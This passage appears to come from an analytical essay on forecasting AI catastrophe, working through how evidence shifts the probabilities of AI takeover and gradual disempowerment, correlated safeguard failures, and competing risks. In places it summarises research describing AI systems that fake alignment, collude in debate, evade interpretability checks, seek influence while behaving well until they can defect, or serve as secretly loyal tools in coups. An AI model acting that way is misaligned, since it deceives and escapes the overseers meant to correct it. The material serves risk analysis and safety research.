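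Real data also rule out most random functions. In *Odds are the sign is right*, Knaeble and Chan (2023) drew random tables and found that about 15% of those with a warning sign for Simpson's paradox contained the paradox. They then examined whether a hidden factor such as folic acid deficiency could explain an association between Zika virus infection and birth defects. When they drew only tables that matched this association and in which birth defects were more common with the hidden factor, the share fell to about 4%.

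A more basic difference between AI forecasts and random functions is their starting probabilities. If every function is equally likely to be drawn, each pathway has an average probability of 50% and the total averages 75%, but few forecasters start from numbers like these. Forecasters also don't encounter evidence at random, because researchers design experiments to test particular dangers. Finding how often the pattern occurs in AI risk would require collecting real pieces of evidence and estimating how each one changed the overlap.

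### When the reversal is impossible

If two pathways are mutually exclusive, the total probability rises by the sum of the two increases. Salmon points out that this also holds for pathways that aren't exclusive, as long as the probability of both occurring stays the same.

The reversal is also impossible if the pathways are independent both before and after the evidence. The total then depends only on the two pathway probabilities and rises when both do.

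The total can fall even if the pathways were independent before the observation, but independence makes this harder. Suppose two independent pathways each have a probability of 5%, so their overlap is 0.25% and the total is 9.75%. An observation then raises each to 5.5%. The total falls only if the overlap now exceeds 1.25%, so an observation that makes each pathway a tenth more likely would have to make their joint occurrence more than five times as likely.

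Koscholke's paper implies two further cases in which the total must rise if both pathways become more likely. In one, the pathways are independent both among the futures where the observation occurs and among those where it doesn't. In the other, once we know that one pathway will occur, the observation doesn't change the probability of the other. For example, if an observation makes a takeover more likely but leaves the probability of a slow loss given a takeover unchanged, the probability that both occur can grow by no more than the probability of a takeover does, so any rise in the probability of a slow loss raises the total.

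A forecaster who doesn't know the overlap after the evidence can sometimes still rule out a fall in the total. Yablo and Fitelson credit the philosopher Matthew Kotzen with a test: if one pathway's new probability is higher than the old total, the total must have risen. In the tournament, the new pathway probability of 0.6 is below the old total of 0.7, so the test doesn't rule out a fall.

There is also a limit on how far the total can fall. With two pathways, the more likely one accounts for at least half of the old total. If that pathway becomes more likely, the new total must be more than half of the old one, because the total is never smaller than the probability of any single pathway. With ten pathways that all become more likely, the same argument guarantees only that the new total is more than a tenth of the old one, so the total could fall much further.

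### The tournament as an AI forecast

For both AI pathways to become more likely while the total falls, the evidence would have to shift probability from one pathway happening alone to both happening together. Suppose we observe that most of the economy comes to run on copies of one AI model rather than on many different models. If that model has a dangerous flaw, every copy has it, and people first lose influence slowly and then suffer a takeover. If the model is sound, neither happens. With many models, a flaw in one can cause a takeover without a slow loss of influence, or a slow loss without a takeover.

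The table sorts 100 equally probable futures, and all its numbers are illustrative. Ten of the futures correspond to the ten chess players. The other 90, 45 in each column, are futures without a catastrophe, so every probability is a tenth of its value in the tournament.

| | One model | Many models | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Takeover alone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow loss alone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
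| Both | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 47 | 46 | 93 |

Before we know whether the economy will run on one model or many, takeover and slow loss each have a probability of 5%, and the total probability of catastrophe is 7%. If the economy comes to run on one model, the probability of each pathway rises to 6%, but the two now occur only together, so the total falls to 6%. If it comes to run on many models, the probability of each pathway falls to 4%, but the two never occur together, so the total rises to 8%.

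Someone who follows only the two pathway probabilities would therefore expect the single model to raise the total and the variety of models to lower it, and would be wrong both times. But the total counts a future with both pathways only once, and the probability of such a future rises from 3% to 6% under the single model. If a slow loss followed by a takeover is worse than either alone, the single model could still be the worse outcome.

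The fall in the total depends heavily on the zeros in the table. Suppose that one future with takeover alone and one with slow loss alone move into the one-model column, and two futures with neither move out of it. The starting probabilities are unchanged, and the overlap still doubles from 3% to 6% given a single model. But each pathway now rises to 8%, and the total rises from 7% to 10%. With the overlap at 6%, the total falls only if the probability of exactly one pathway drops from 4% to below 1%. So the observation has to nearly eliminate the futures in which only one pathway occurs, as well as make the pathways more likely to occur together.

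## Models of shared causes: pathways that tend to occur together

A shared cause is a condition that changes the probability of several pathways in the same direction. One example is a dangerous flaw in a single AI model that runs most of the economy. Another possible shared cause, labeled S here, is that the standard techniques for aligning AI systems stop working once the systems are capable enough.

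Suppose, purely for illustration, that S has a probability of 20%, and that takeover and the slow loss of influence each have a probability of 40% if S holds and 2.5% if it doesn't. The probability of a takeover is then

P(takeover) = 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 10%,

and the slow loss also comes to 10%. Suppose too that the pathways are independent once we know whether S holds. The probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, if S holds, and 1 − 0.975², or 4.94%, if it doesn't, so

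P(C) = 0.20 × 64% + 0.80 × 4.94% = 16.8%.

If the pathways were independent overall, the total would be 19%. It is lower here because both pathways occur in 3.25% of futures instead of 1%. Neither pathway causes the other, but S holds in 80% of the futures with a takeover, so the probability of the slow loss is 32.5% in those futures.

### Three reasons to expect a takeover

Suppose the probability of a takeover rises from 10% to 17.5%. The effect on the total depends on why it rose.

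One possible reason is news about S. For example, new tests might suggest that alignment techniques are failing on the most capable systems. If such results are 2.7 times as likely when S holds as when it doesn't, they raise the probability of S from 20% to 40%. Each pathway's probability then rises to 17.5%, and the total rises to 28.6%.

The reason might instead be specific to takeovers. Suppose the forecaster had assumed that an emergency shutdown system would work in three cases out of seven, whether or not S holds, and would prevent a takeover whenever it worked. An inspection then shows that it doesn't work. The probability of a takeover rises from 40% to 70% if S holds and from 2.5% to 4.4% if it doesn't, which averages to 17.5%. The inspection gives no evidence about alignment techniques, so the probability of S stays at 20% and that of the slow loss at 10%, and the total rises only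 to 21.8%.

A third possibility is a sign of the takeover itself, such as an AI system secretly gathering computing power. Suppose this sign is 1.9 times as likely if a takeover is coming, and that it has no other connection to S or the slow loss. It still raises the probability of S, because a takeover is more likely when alignment techniques fail, and so the probability of the slow loss also rises a little.

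| News | S | Takeover | Slow loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 10% | 16.8% |
| Shutdown system doesn't work | 20% | 17.5% | 10% | 21.8% |
| Signs of a coming takeover | 25% | 17.5% | 11.9% | 23.7% |
| Alignment techniques are failing | 40% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.6% |

A forecaster who records only that the probability of takeover rose to 17.5% therefore can't tell whether the total rose by five points or by almost twelve. Good news can also change the total by different amounts. Proof that alignment techniques work would lower the total to 4.9%, but a shutdown system that prevented every takeover would lower it only to 10%, because the slow loss would be as likely as before.

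In this model, news that bears only on S cannot raise the probability of both pathways and lower the total, because each percentage point added to S adds 0.375 points to each pathway and 0.59 points to the total. That could happen in the one-model economy example because the two pathways there were not independent given the cause.

### Does correlation lower the total?

People sometimes argue that an estimate built from many pathways is too high because the pathways are correlated, and they are right if the pathway probabilities stay fixed. Someone who had put both pathways at 10% and treated them as independent should lower the total from 19% to 16.8% after learning only about the dependence in this model. Stronger dependence lowers the total further, down to the Fréchet limit of 10%.

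A copula, a function that combines the separate probabilities of several outcomes into the probability that they occur together, makes it easy to vary the dependence in this way. For independent events, the function is multiplication. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using copulas to work out how failures combine when a business uses AI in linked stages, such as forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. An analyst can set the distribution of losses at each stage, then choose the dependence between stages.

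But when forecasters learn how pathways depend on each other, they usually also learn something about how likely each pathway is. Suppose a forecaster assumes that alignment techniques will work, and so puts each pathway at 2.5% and the total at 4.9%. A colleague then points out that the techniques have a 20% chance of failing. This makes the pathways correlated, but it also raises each of them to 10%, and the total more than triples to 16.8%. If the pathways had risen to 10% and stayed independent, the total would have been 19%. The correlation cancels only about two of the fourteen percentage points that the higher probabilities would otherwise have added.

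Whether the total should fall depends on how the forecaster arrived at the original 10%. A forecaster who had already averaged over the chance that alignment techniques fail should keep the pathway probabilities the same and lower the total, but one who had never considered that chance should raise both pathway probabilities. Even a small rise can cancel the effect of the correlation. If the discovery moves each pathway from 10% to 11.4%, with S at 24%, the total returns to 19%.

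### Safeguards that fail together

Correlation between safeguard failures has the opposite effect and raises the probability of catastrophe. Many AI developers rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one alignment technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, the probability that they all fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, the same as for one of them alone and ten times that of the more reliable technique.

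Even a correlation far from perfect matters. If each of the ten techniques fails with probability 40% when S holds and 2.5% when it doesn't, each still fails 10% of the time overall. But the probability that all ten fail is about 1 in 48,000, roughly 200,000 times the probability if the failures were independent.

*Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (Lambert, 1975) considers components that tend to fail together because they share an environment or a load. Assuming that these components fail independently overestimates the risk in a series system, where any one failure is enough to bring the system down, and underestimates it in a parallel system, where every component must fail. The total probability of catastrophe has the form of a series system when any one pathway is enough to cause catastrophe, while defence in depth has the form of a parallel system because every layer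 must fail.

An AI risk estimate often contains both. Suppose each pathway has two safeguards and occurs only if both fail, and each of the four safeguards fails 10% of the time. The table compares this case with the earlier one, in which each pathway had a fixed probability of 10%.

| Dependence | Total with each pathway fixed at 10% | Total with each safeguard fixed at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 2.0% |
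| Shared cause S | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, the shared cause raises the probability of each pathway from 1% to 3.25% because it makes that pathway's two safeguards fail together more often. It also makes the two pathways more likely to occur together, but this lowers the total by less than half a percentage point. The claim that correlation lowers a disjunctive total therefore holds when each pathway's probability is fixed, but not here, where correlated safeguard failures raise those probabilities.

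Do real alignment techniques fail together? Dung and Mai examine seven techniques and seven failure modes, which they define as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to the way companies now train AI models: training on human ratings of a model's answers, training on ratings by another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

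- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be little easier than producing it.
- Models behave well in training but generalise from it in dangerous ways.

Other techniques have different weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge. This could expose a model that is pretending to be aligned, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. It avoids the collusion problem because it doesn't depend on a second AI, but a model that learned early to deceive might evade it. Dung and Mai conclude that the two together would cover almost every failure mode on their list, if developers can make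 them compatible. Dangerous generalisation would remain, since it threatens six of the seven techniques.

A shared failure mode has the same structure as S because one condition makes several techniques more likely to fail. But Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely each condition is or how often each technique would fail under it, so nobody can calculate a correlation from their table. They call the analysis exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification, in which a human breaks a task into parts for AI helpers, as not vulnerable to early deception in the table but treat it as vulnerable in the discussion. The evidence that today's cheap techniques share weaknesses is therefore a reasoned judgement about how they work, not a measurement of how often they fail together.

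Their advice to favour techniques with different weaknesses holds up in the model. Suppose a developer has one technique that fails 10% of the time. Adding another that fails 10% of the time and shares cause S leaves a 3.25% chance that both fail. Adding an independent technique that fails 30% of the time leaves a 3% chance, even though that technique fails three times as often by itself.

### How nuclear engineers count shared failures

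Nuclear power plants install duplicate pumps, valves and generators, but a single cause can disable several of them. That cause might be a design mistake, a flood or the same maintenance error on every pump. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the plants' risk assessments have to allow for it.

The simplest way to estimate the risk is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable every component in its group. Beta is the fraction of the component's failures that are of the shared kind. If a component fails with probability Q, a common-cause failure has probability beta × Q. For two components, the probability that both fail is approximately

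P(both fail) = beta × Q + [(1 − beta) × Q]².

Suppose each pump fails 1% of the time when the plant needs it, and beta is 10%. The probability that both fail is then about 0.108%, about 11 times the 0.01% it would be if the pumps failed independently. But the probability that at least one fails drops only from 1.99% to 1.89%. When failures are rare, even a small beta can account for most of the risk that all components fail, but it hardly changes the risk that at least one does.

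To estimate beta, engineers need records of how many components failed in each incident. Suppose a plant tries to start a pair of pumps 5,000 times, and one pump fails on 90 occasions and both fail on 5. Of the 100 pump failures, 10 occurred in shared incidents, so beta is 10%. Engineers also need the number of attempted starts to calculate the failure probability Q, which here is 100 failures in 10,000 pump starts, or 1%. They also have to judge whether two failures in the same incident had a common cause or happened together by chance.

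The model's weakness is that it assumes a shared cause disables the whole group. This makes no difference for two pumps, but in a group of four, a maintenance error might disable only two or three. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessments of commercial nuclear plants now mostly use the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models. Both have separate parameters for failures that affect two components, three components and so on, so they need more detailed records.

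AI developers could collect similar data on some safeguards. For example, they could attack a model thousands of times and count how often an attack gets past both the model's training to refuse harmful requests and a separate filter. The resulting beta would depend on which attacks they tried, and it might not apply to a more capable model. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so there is no comparable record for the pathways themselves. Even for software in nuclear plants, a much narrower problem, analysts lack enough failure data to estimate these parameters in the usual way.

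### Too many correlations to estimate

Most AI risk models avoid dealing with shared causes by assuming independence. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say that this assumption is rarely justified. They give the example of cyberattacks, where an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. If an attack needs both abilities, treating them as independent makes the attack look less likely than it is.

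Correlations are difficult to model because their number grows quickly with the number of parameters. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling n roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45, and they take this as a reason to use few parameters. They also warn that modelling the dependence can introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling it.

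Even estimates for every pair of events would not be enough to calculate the overall risk. The table shows ten events, each with a probability of 10%, under four kinds of dependence. If the events are safeguard failures, the overall risk is the probability that all ten occur, whereas for pathways it is the probability that at least one occurs.

| Dependence | A given pair | All ten | At least one |
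|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| Shared cause S | 3.25% | 1 in 48,000 | 38% |
| Beta factor of 10% | 1.8% | 1 in 100 | 62% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 1 in 10 | 10% |

With the beta factor, any two safeguards fail together less often than under S, but all ten fail together almost 500 times as often. The common cause in the beta-factor model always disables every safeguard, while under S each one still has a 60% chance of holding. Comparing the two models by their pairwise correlations would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which one makes defence in depth less reliable. A beta of 10% is enough to make Dung and Mai's ten techniques no better than their single technique that fails 1% of the time.

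The choice of model also matters for pathways. With two pathways at 10% each, the shared cause S lowered the total from 19% to 16.8%, but with ten it lowers the total from 65% to 38%. Forecasters who list many pathways therefore have more reason to worry about dependence than those who list few.

A complete description of how ten yes-or-no events depend on each other needs 1,023 probabilities. A shared-cause model needs only 21, one for S and two for each event, because it assumes that S explains all the dependence. This model is a small Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions affect which others, with a table of conditional probabilities for each. The number of probabilities grows quickly as the analyst adds causes. With five independent yes-or-no causes that each affect all ten events, every event needs 32 probabilities, and the model needs 325. Jackson and colleagues list this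 growth among the main limitations of Bayesian networks.

They suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Any disagreement between the models shows which assumptions matter. This seems the most practical approach for a question about evidence, because the direction of a change may be clearer than its size. In the two-pathway example, all three pieces of news raised the total, by between five and twelve points, so a forecaster who couldn't tell which piece had arrived would still know to raise the estimate.

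### When a pause is bad news

A shared cause can also affect how people respond to the risk. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a leading developer is more likely to pause its work if alignment is hard.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pause | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe with a pause | 35% | 2% |
| Probability of catastrophe without a pause | 45% | 5% |

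Catastrophe is less likely with a pause than without one, whether alignment is hard or easy. Before anyone knows whether the developer will pause, the total probability of catastrophe is 37% if alignment is hard and 4.4% if it is easy, which averages to 20.7%.

The developer then pauses. By Bayes' rule, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 80%, and the total becomes

P(C | pause) = 0.80 × 35% + 0.20 × 2% = 28.4%.

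If the developer had carried on, the total would have fallen to 13%. Seeing a pause raises the total by almost eight points, even though pauses go with lower risk in both cases, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The evidence a pause gives about alignment would by itself raise the total to 30.5%, but the lower risk that comes with pausing reduces this to 28.4%.

The result is not an argument against pausing, because a mandatory pause could still lower the total risk. Suppose that only the difficulty of alignment affects both the decision to pause and the risk, so that the differences within each column are effects of the pause. If a law forced the developer to pause whether alignment was hard or easy, the pause would not be evidence of the difficulty, and the total would be the average of 35% and 2%, or 18.5%. If a law forbade pausing, the total would be 25%. Jackson and colleagues credit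 the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the mathematics for predicting the effects of interventions like these, as opposed to drawing inferences from what people choose.

A developer's decision to pause can be a good one even if the announcement is bad news about the world and raises the estimated total probability of catastrophe. The higher total doesn't show that pausing is dangerous, just as the higher death rate among people in hospital doesn't show that people should avoid doctors. Supporters of the pause would also be wrong to insist that the total must fall as soon as the developer announces it.

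The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely a pause is when alignment is hard than when it is easy. If a pause had a 59% probability when alignment is hard and 41% when it is easy, the two effects would cancel, leaving the total unchanged. With a smaller difference, a pause would lower the total. Real developers might also pause after a security breach or because they run short of money, which would make a pause weaker evidence that alignment is hard.

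The effect of a pause announcement on the total also depends on how sure the forecaster already is that alignment is hard. Someone who agrees with every number in the table but is already 95% sure starts with a total of 35.4%. The announcement can barely raise their estimate of the difficulty, so the lower risk that comes with pausing matters more, and their total falls to 34.6%.

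## Models of trade-offs and competition: pathways that tend to exclude each other

A trade-off variable is a condition that makes one pathway likelier and another less likely. The pace of AI progress may be one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that sudden takeover and the slow loss of influence are exclusive pathways with these probabilities:

| | Abrupt progress | Gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
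| Sudden takeover | 15% | 2% |
| Slow loss of influence | 1% | 13% |
| Total | 16% | 15% |

A forecaster who thinks abrupt and gradual progress are equally likely gives takeover a probability of 8.5% and the slow loss 7.0%, for a total of 15.5%. AI capabilities then rise steadily for several years, which the forecaster considers nine times as likely under gradual progress as under abrupt progress. The forecaster therefore lowers the probability of abrupt progress from 50% to 10%. The probability of takeover falls to 3.3% and that of the slow loss rises to 11.8%, so the total falls only to 15.1%.

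The law of total probability explains why the total hardly moves:

P(C) = P(abrupt) × P(C | abrupt) + P(gradual) × P(C | gradual).

If the observation bears on catastrophe only through the pace of progress, it leaves the two conditional probabilities at 16% and 15%. Subtracting the old total from the new one then gives

**change in total = change in P(abrupt) × [P(C | abrupt) − P(C | gradual)].**

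Here that is −0.40 × (16% − 15%), or −0.4 percentage points. The same formula works for each pathway. The probability of takeover changes by −0.40 × 13 = −5.2 points, and the probability of the slow loss changes by −0.40 × (−12) = +4.8 points.

The total is a weighted average of 16% and 15%, so evidence only about the pace of progress cannot move it outside that range. Even learning for certain whether progress will be abrupt would change this forecaster's total by only half a point.

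### Changing one input

The near-cancellation depends on the numbers in the table. The next table keeps the same news and changes only the probability of the slow loss given gradual progress.

| Slow loss if progress is gradual | Takeover | Slow loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.5% → 3.3% | 2.0% → 2.8% | 10.5% → 6.1% |
| 13% | 8.5% → 3.3% | 7.0% → 11.8% | 15.5% → 15.1% |
| 30% | 8.5% → 3.3% | 15.5% → 27.1% | 24.0% → 30.4% |

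The probability of takeover falls and that of the slow loss rises in every row, but the total drops by more than four percentage points in the top row and rises by more than six in the bottom one. The total would stay the same if the slow loss had a 14% probability under gradual progress, because both kinds of world would then be equally dangerous. Two forecasters who agree that progress now looks gradual, and agree about takeover, can therefore disagree about whether the total has risen or fallen. Further evidence about the pace of progress won't resolve this, because they disagree about how dangerous a gradual world is.

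Splitting progress into only two kinds can also hide the fact that news of slower progress can either lower or raise the total probability of catastrophe. Suppose a moderate pace is the safest, with a probability of catastrophe of 16% under abrupt progress, 8% under moderate and 15% under gradual. If the three paces start with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the overall total is 12.5%. News that moves 20 points of probability from abrupt to moderate lowers the total to 10.9%. News that moves 20 points from abrupt and 20 from moderate, all to gradual, raises it to 13.7%.

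The formula also fails if the observation affects the probability of catastrophe other than through the pace of progress. Progress might be gradual because governments have started to enforce safety rules, which would make a gradual world safer than the forecaster had assumed. If the probability of catastrophe given gradual progress drops from 15% to 12%, the total probability falls to 12.4%. Of that 3.1-point fall, 0.4 points come from the pace and 2.7 from the rules.

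A trade-off variable is enough to make pathways negatively correlated, even if they don't exclude each other, just as a shared cause makes them positively correlated. If takeover and the slow loss were independent within each kind of world, both would occur in about 0.2% of futures, compared with 0.6% if they were independent overall.

### Does a slower pace exchange one danger for another?

Some of the best-known writing on these pathways only partly supports treating the pace of progress as a trade-off variable. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes a slow failure and a sudden one. In the slow failure, machine learning becomes better at achieving goals people can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, than the goals they care about, such as preventing crime. Human reasoning gradually becomes unable to compete, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that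 something has gone wrong. In the sudden failure, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while that is useful to them, and stop once the world could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once.

Christiano accepts part of the trade-off. Both failures he describes assume that society has deployed AI widely, and he thinks faster progress makes that less likely. If progress is very fast, he expects something closer to the stereotype of a single powerful system that takes its creators by surprise.

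But he also thinks that both problems are worse when progress is relatively fast, and that in the fastest cases much the same problems would arise inside one AI lab. If so, the probability of the slow loss of influence shouldn't drop to 1% when progress is abrupt. Suppose it is 14% instead, so that the total given abrupt progress is 29%. News of gradual progress then lowers the probability of takeover from 8.5% to 3.3%, that of the slow loss from 13.5% to 13.1%, and the total from 22% to 16.4%. This one change makes the pace of progress a shared cause of both pathways, and gradual progress is clearly good news.

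*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that incremental progress is dangerous too, which supports a different part of the table, the substantial probability of the slow loss when progress is gradual. The argument doesn't support a small probability when progress is abrupt, because machines that suddenly became cheaper and better than human workers would also displace them. With abrupt progress, the slow loss would be unlikely mainly if something else happened first.

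*Gradual Disempowerment* describes trade-offs within the slow pathway. If AI takes over most work, the state could tax AI companies and support everyone else. This would protect people's incomes, but the government would have less reason to listen to citizens once it no longer depended on their taxes, and citizens would have less power to object because they depended on its support. A state that regulates AI-made culture to protect people also gains power over what they think, while giving citizens more control over the state would leave it more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. A fix for one loss of influence can therefore make another more likely. Over the whole process, though, the paper predicts that losses in the economy, culture and politics will reinforce one another, so it treats them as correlated.

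The two pathways may also be stages of a single process. Christiano thinks that influence-seeking systems, once entrenched, could turn the slow failure into a rapid and much worse loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly defines gradual loss of control as a process in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

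A forecaster then has to decide which pathway such a future belongs to. Suppose 4 of the 13 percentage points for slow loss under gradual progress are futures in which the decline ends in a takeover. If the forecaster counts them as takeovers, the probabilities under gradual progress become 6% for takeover and 9% for slow loss. The news then lowers the probability of takeover from 10.5% to 6.9%, rather than from 8.5% to 3.3%, and raises that of slow loss from 5.0% to 8.2%. The total still falls from 15.5% to 15.1%, because relabelling a catastrophe doesn't change its probability.

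The critique in *Why do we need social singularity?* bears on the 13% itself. It argues that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back, so society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. If people notice what is happening and resist, a gradual world is safer than those scenarios imply. However, the paper also predicts that AI will provoke serious social conflict, possibly before the technology is very advanced, simply because people expect advanced AI to arrive. Gradual technical progress could therefore still bring an abrupt break in society. If such a conflict could itself become catastrophic, the gradual column needs another row for it, and the column's total might not fall.

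### Shares of catastrophe and probabilities of catastrophe

Some models make pathways look like substitutes because their probabilities have to add up to a fixed number. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an AI forecasting contest, sorts all AGI-related catastrophes into mutually exclusive classes. It splits them by how intense competition is, how fast AI capabilities rise (the speed of takeoff), whether one AI project or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. It gives each branch a probability that assumes a catastrophe happens, such as 40% for fast takeoff and 60% for slow takeoff.

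The model calculates the overall probability of a catastrophe, 26% if AGI arrives by 2070, outside this tree, using public Metaculus forecasts and a separate estimate of when AGI will arrive. Making fast takeoff more likely in the tree therefore wouldn't change the 26%. It would only change how the 26% divides between loss of control and other catastrophes, and what share of catastrophes the world could recover from.

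In the model, loss of control accounts for 35% of catastrophes and everything else for 65%. Loss of control has a larger share when takeoff is fast, but other catastrophes don't necessarily become less likely, because the overall probability may rise too. Suppose news of fast takeoff cuts the share of other catastrophes from 65% to 50% but raises the probability of any catastrophe from 26% to 40%. The probability of the other catastrophes then rises from 16.9% to 20%. A falling share is therefore evidence of a trade-off only if the total is known to have stayed the same.

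### Wide access or concentrated power

A second proposed trade-off concerns how many people control advanced AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. Today even dictators need soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. AI systems could replace those people and be loyal to a single leader, openly or in secret, and only a few people might have access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk significantly higher if only one project develops frontier AI, and they recommend sharing its capabilities with several independent groups.

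Spreading AI more widely could increase other risks. *AI centralization and the One Ring* is written as a one-sided case against centralisation, but it concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. Davidson and colleagues make a similar concession when they advise governments to avoid centralising AI development "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks".

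The formula for the pace of progress also applies here. The table gives illustrative probabilities for two forecasters who agree about coups but disagree about takeovers by AI systems. It treats these pathways as mutually exclusive.

| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 8% | 3% |
| AI takeover, first forecaster | 6% | 10% |
| AI takeover, second forecaster | 12% | 20% |
| Total, first forecaster | 14% | 13% |
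| Total, second forecaster | 20% | 23% |

Suppose a government announces a plan to merge the leading AI companies, which raises the probability of a single project from 20% to 90%. The first forecaster's total rises by 0.7 points and the second's falls by 2.1. Both now consider a coup more likely and an AI takeover less likely. Their totals move in opposite directions because the second forecaster thinks AI takeover is the larger danger and that a single project would prevent more of it.

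Researchers don't know which of these forecasters is closer to the truth. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. A single project would end the race between Western companies, and Forethought thinks it might be easier to protect from theft. But China could respond by speeding up. If the race with China got worse, a single project might not lower the risk of AI takeover at all, and then there would be no trade-off between takeover risk and concentration of power.

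Davidson and colleagues doubt that there is usually a trade-off between preventing coups and preventing AI takeover. The Alignment Forum post introducing their work, *AI-enabled coups*, says that the threat models are similar and that many of the same measures help against both. Checking an AI system for hidden goals can reveal secret loyalty to a person as well as plans of its own, and strong security makes tampering harder in both cases. A reply in the comments says that some measures against coups could make AI takeover more likely, but that they typically don't.

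Whether the dangers trade off therefore depends on the measure taken. News that companies have started thorough audits should lower both probabilities, but news that they have shared their most capable models widely might lower one and raise the other.

### When the first catastrophe forestalls the rest

Evidence that makes one pathway less likely can also make another more likely, even if it doesn't make the second more dangerous, because whichever catastrophe comes first may prevent the other. Statisticians call these competing risks. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as any event that makes it impossible for the event of interest to occur. Someone who dies of heart disease, for example, can't later die of prostate cancer. Similarly, an AI takeover that kills everyone rules out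 a later, gradual loss of human influence.

Models of competing risks usually start from hazards. A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among those who have so far escaped every competing event. Suppose that takeover and the slow loss each have a constant hazard of 0.01 a year, so that a world still free of catastrophe has about a 1% chance of each in the coming year. Over 50 years,

P(C) = 1 − exp(−(0.01 + 0.01) × 50) = 63.2%.

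The probability that a given pathway comes first is its share of the combined hazard times this total. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give the formula for a constant hazard h₁ competing with another, h₂, over t years:

P(pathway 1 comes first) = h₁ / (h₁ + h₂) × [1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂) × t)].

With equal hazards, each pathway has a probability of 31.6%.

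Now suppose that better security halves the hazard of takeover to 0.005. The total probability falls to 52.8% and the probability of takeover to 17.6%, but the probability of the slow loss rises to 35.2%. The slow loss becomes more likely, even though its hazard is still 0.01, because a takeover is less likely to happen first.

The security measures can raise the probability of the slow loss just by preventing takeovers, without making the slow loss itself more dangerous. Young and colleagues distinguish an intervention's total effect on an event, which includes any effect that works by changing the competing events, from its direct effect, which is the effect it would have if the competing events could not happen. If the two pathways are otherwise unconnected, the slow loss would have a probability of 39.3% in a world where takeovers were impossible, with or without the new security. The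 measures therefore have no direct effect on it, and their total effect of 3.6 points comes entirely from the takeovers they prevent.

Competition between pathways differs from a trade-off in what it does to the total. A trade-off variable can raise the total while making one pathway less likely, but halving one hazard while the other stays the same always lowers the total. Some of the worlds that escape a takeover later lose influence slowly, but unless the period is endless, some escape both. How many escape depends on the length of the period:

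| Period | Takeover | Slow loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.76% → 2.41% | 4.76% → 4.82% | 9.52% → 7.23% |
| 50 years | 31.6% → 17.6% | 31.6% → 35.2% | 63.2% → 52.8% |
| 500 years | 50.0% → 33.3% | 50.0% → 66.6% | 100.0% → 99.9% |

Over five years, the rise in the probability of the slow loss offsets less than 3% of the fall in the probability of takeover. It offsets a quarter of the fall over 50 years and nearly all of it over 500 years. Competition between pathways therefore hardly matters in a short-term forecast with a low total probability of catastrophe. In a forecast for the distant future, preventing one catastrophe mostly changes which one occurs, unless the other hazards fall as well.

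A pathway can become more likely even as its own hazard falls. Koller and colleagues imagine a trial in which a disease has a hazard of 1 and all other causes of death have a combined hazard of 0.5. A treatment reduces the first by 40%, to 0.6, and the second by 20%, to 0.4. Without the treatment, other causes eventually account for a third of all deaths (0.5 out of 1.5). With it, they account for 40% (0.4 out of 1.0), even though the treatment makes patients less likely to die of them at any given moment.

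An estimate of one pathway's probability is ambiguous when another catastrophe could come first. Asked for the probability of a takeover within 50 years, one forecaster might answer 31.6%, the chance that it happens given that the slow loss could come first. Another, using the same hazard, might set all other catastrophes aside and answer 39.3%. Statisticians call the first a crude probability and the second a net probability.

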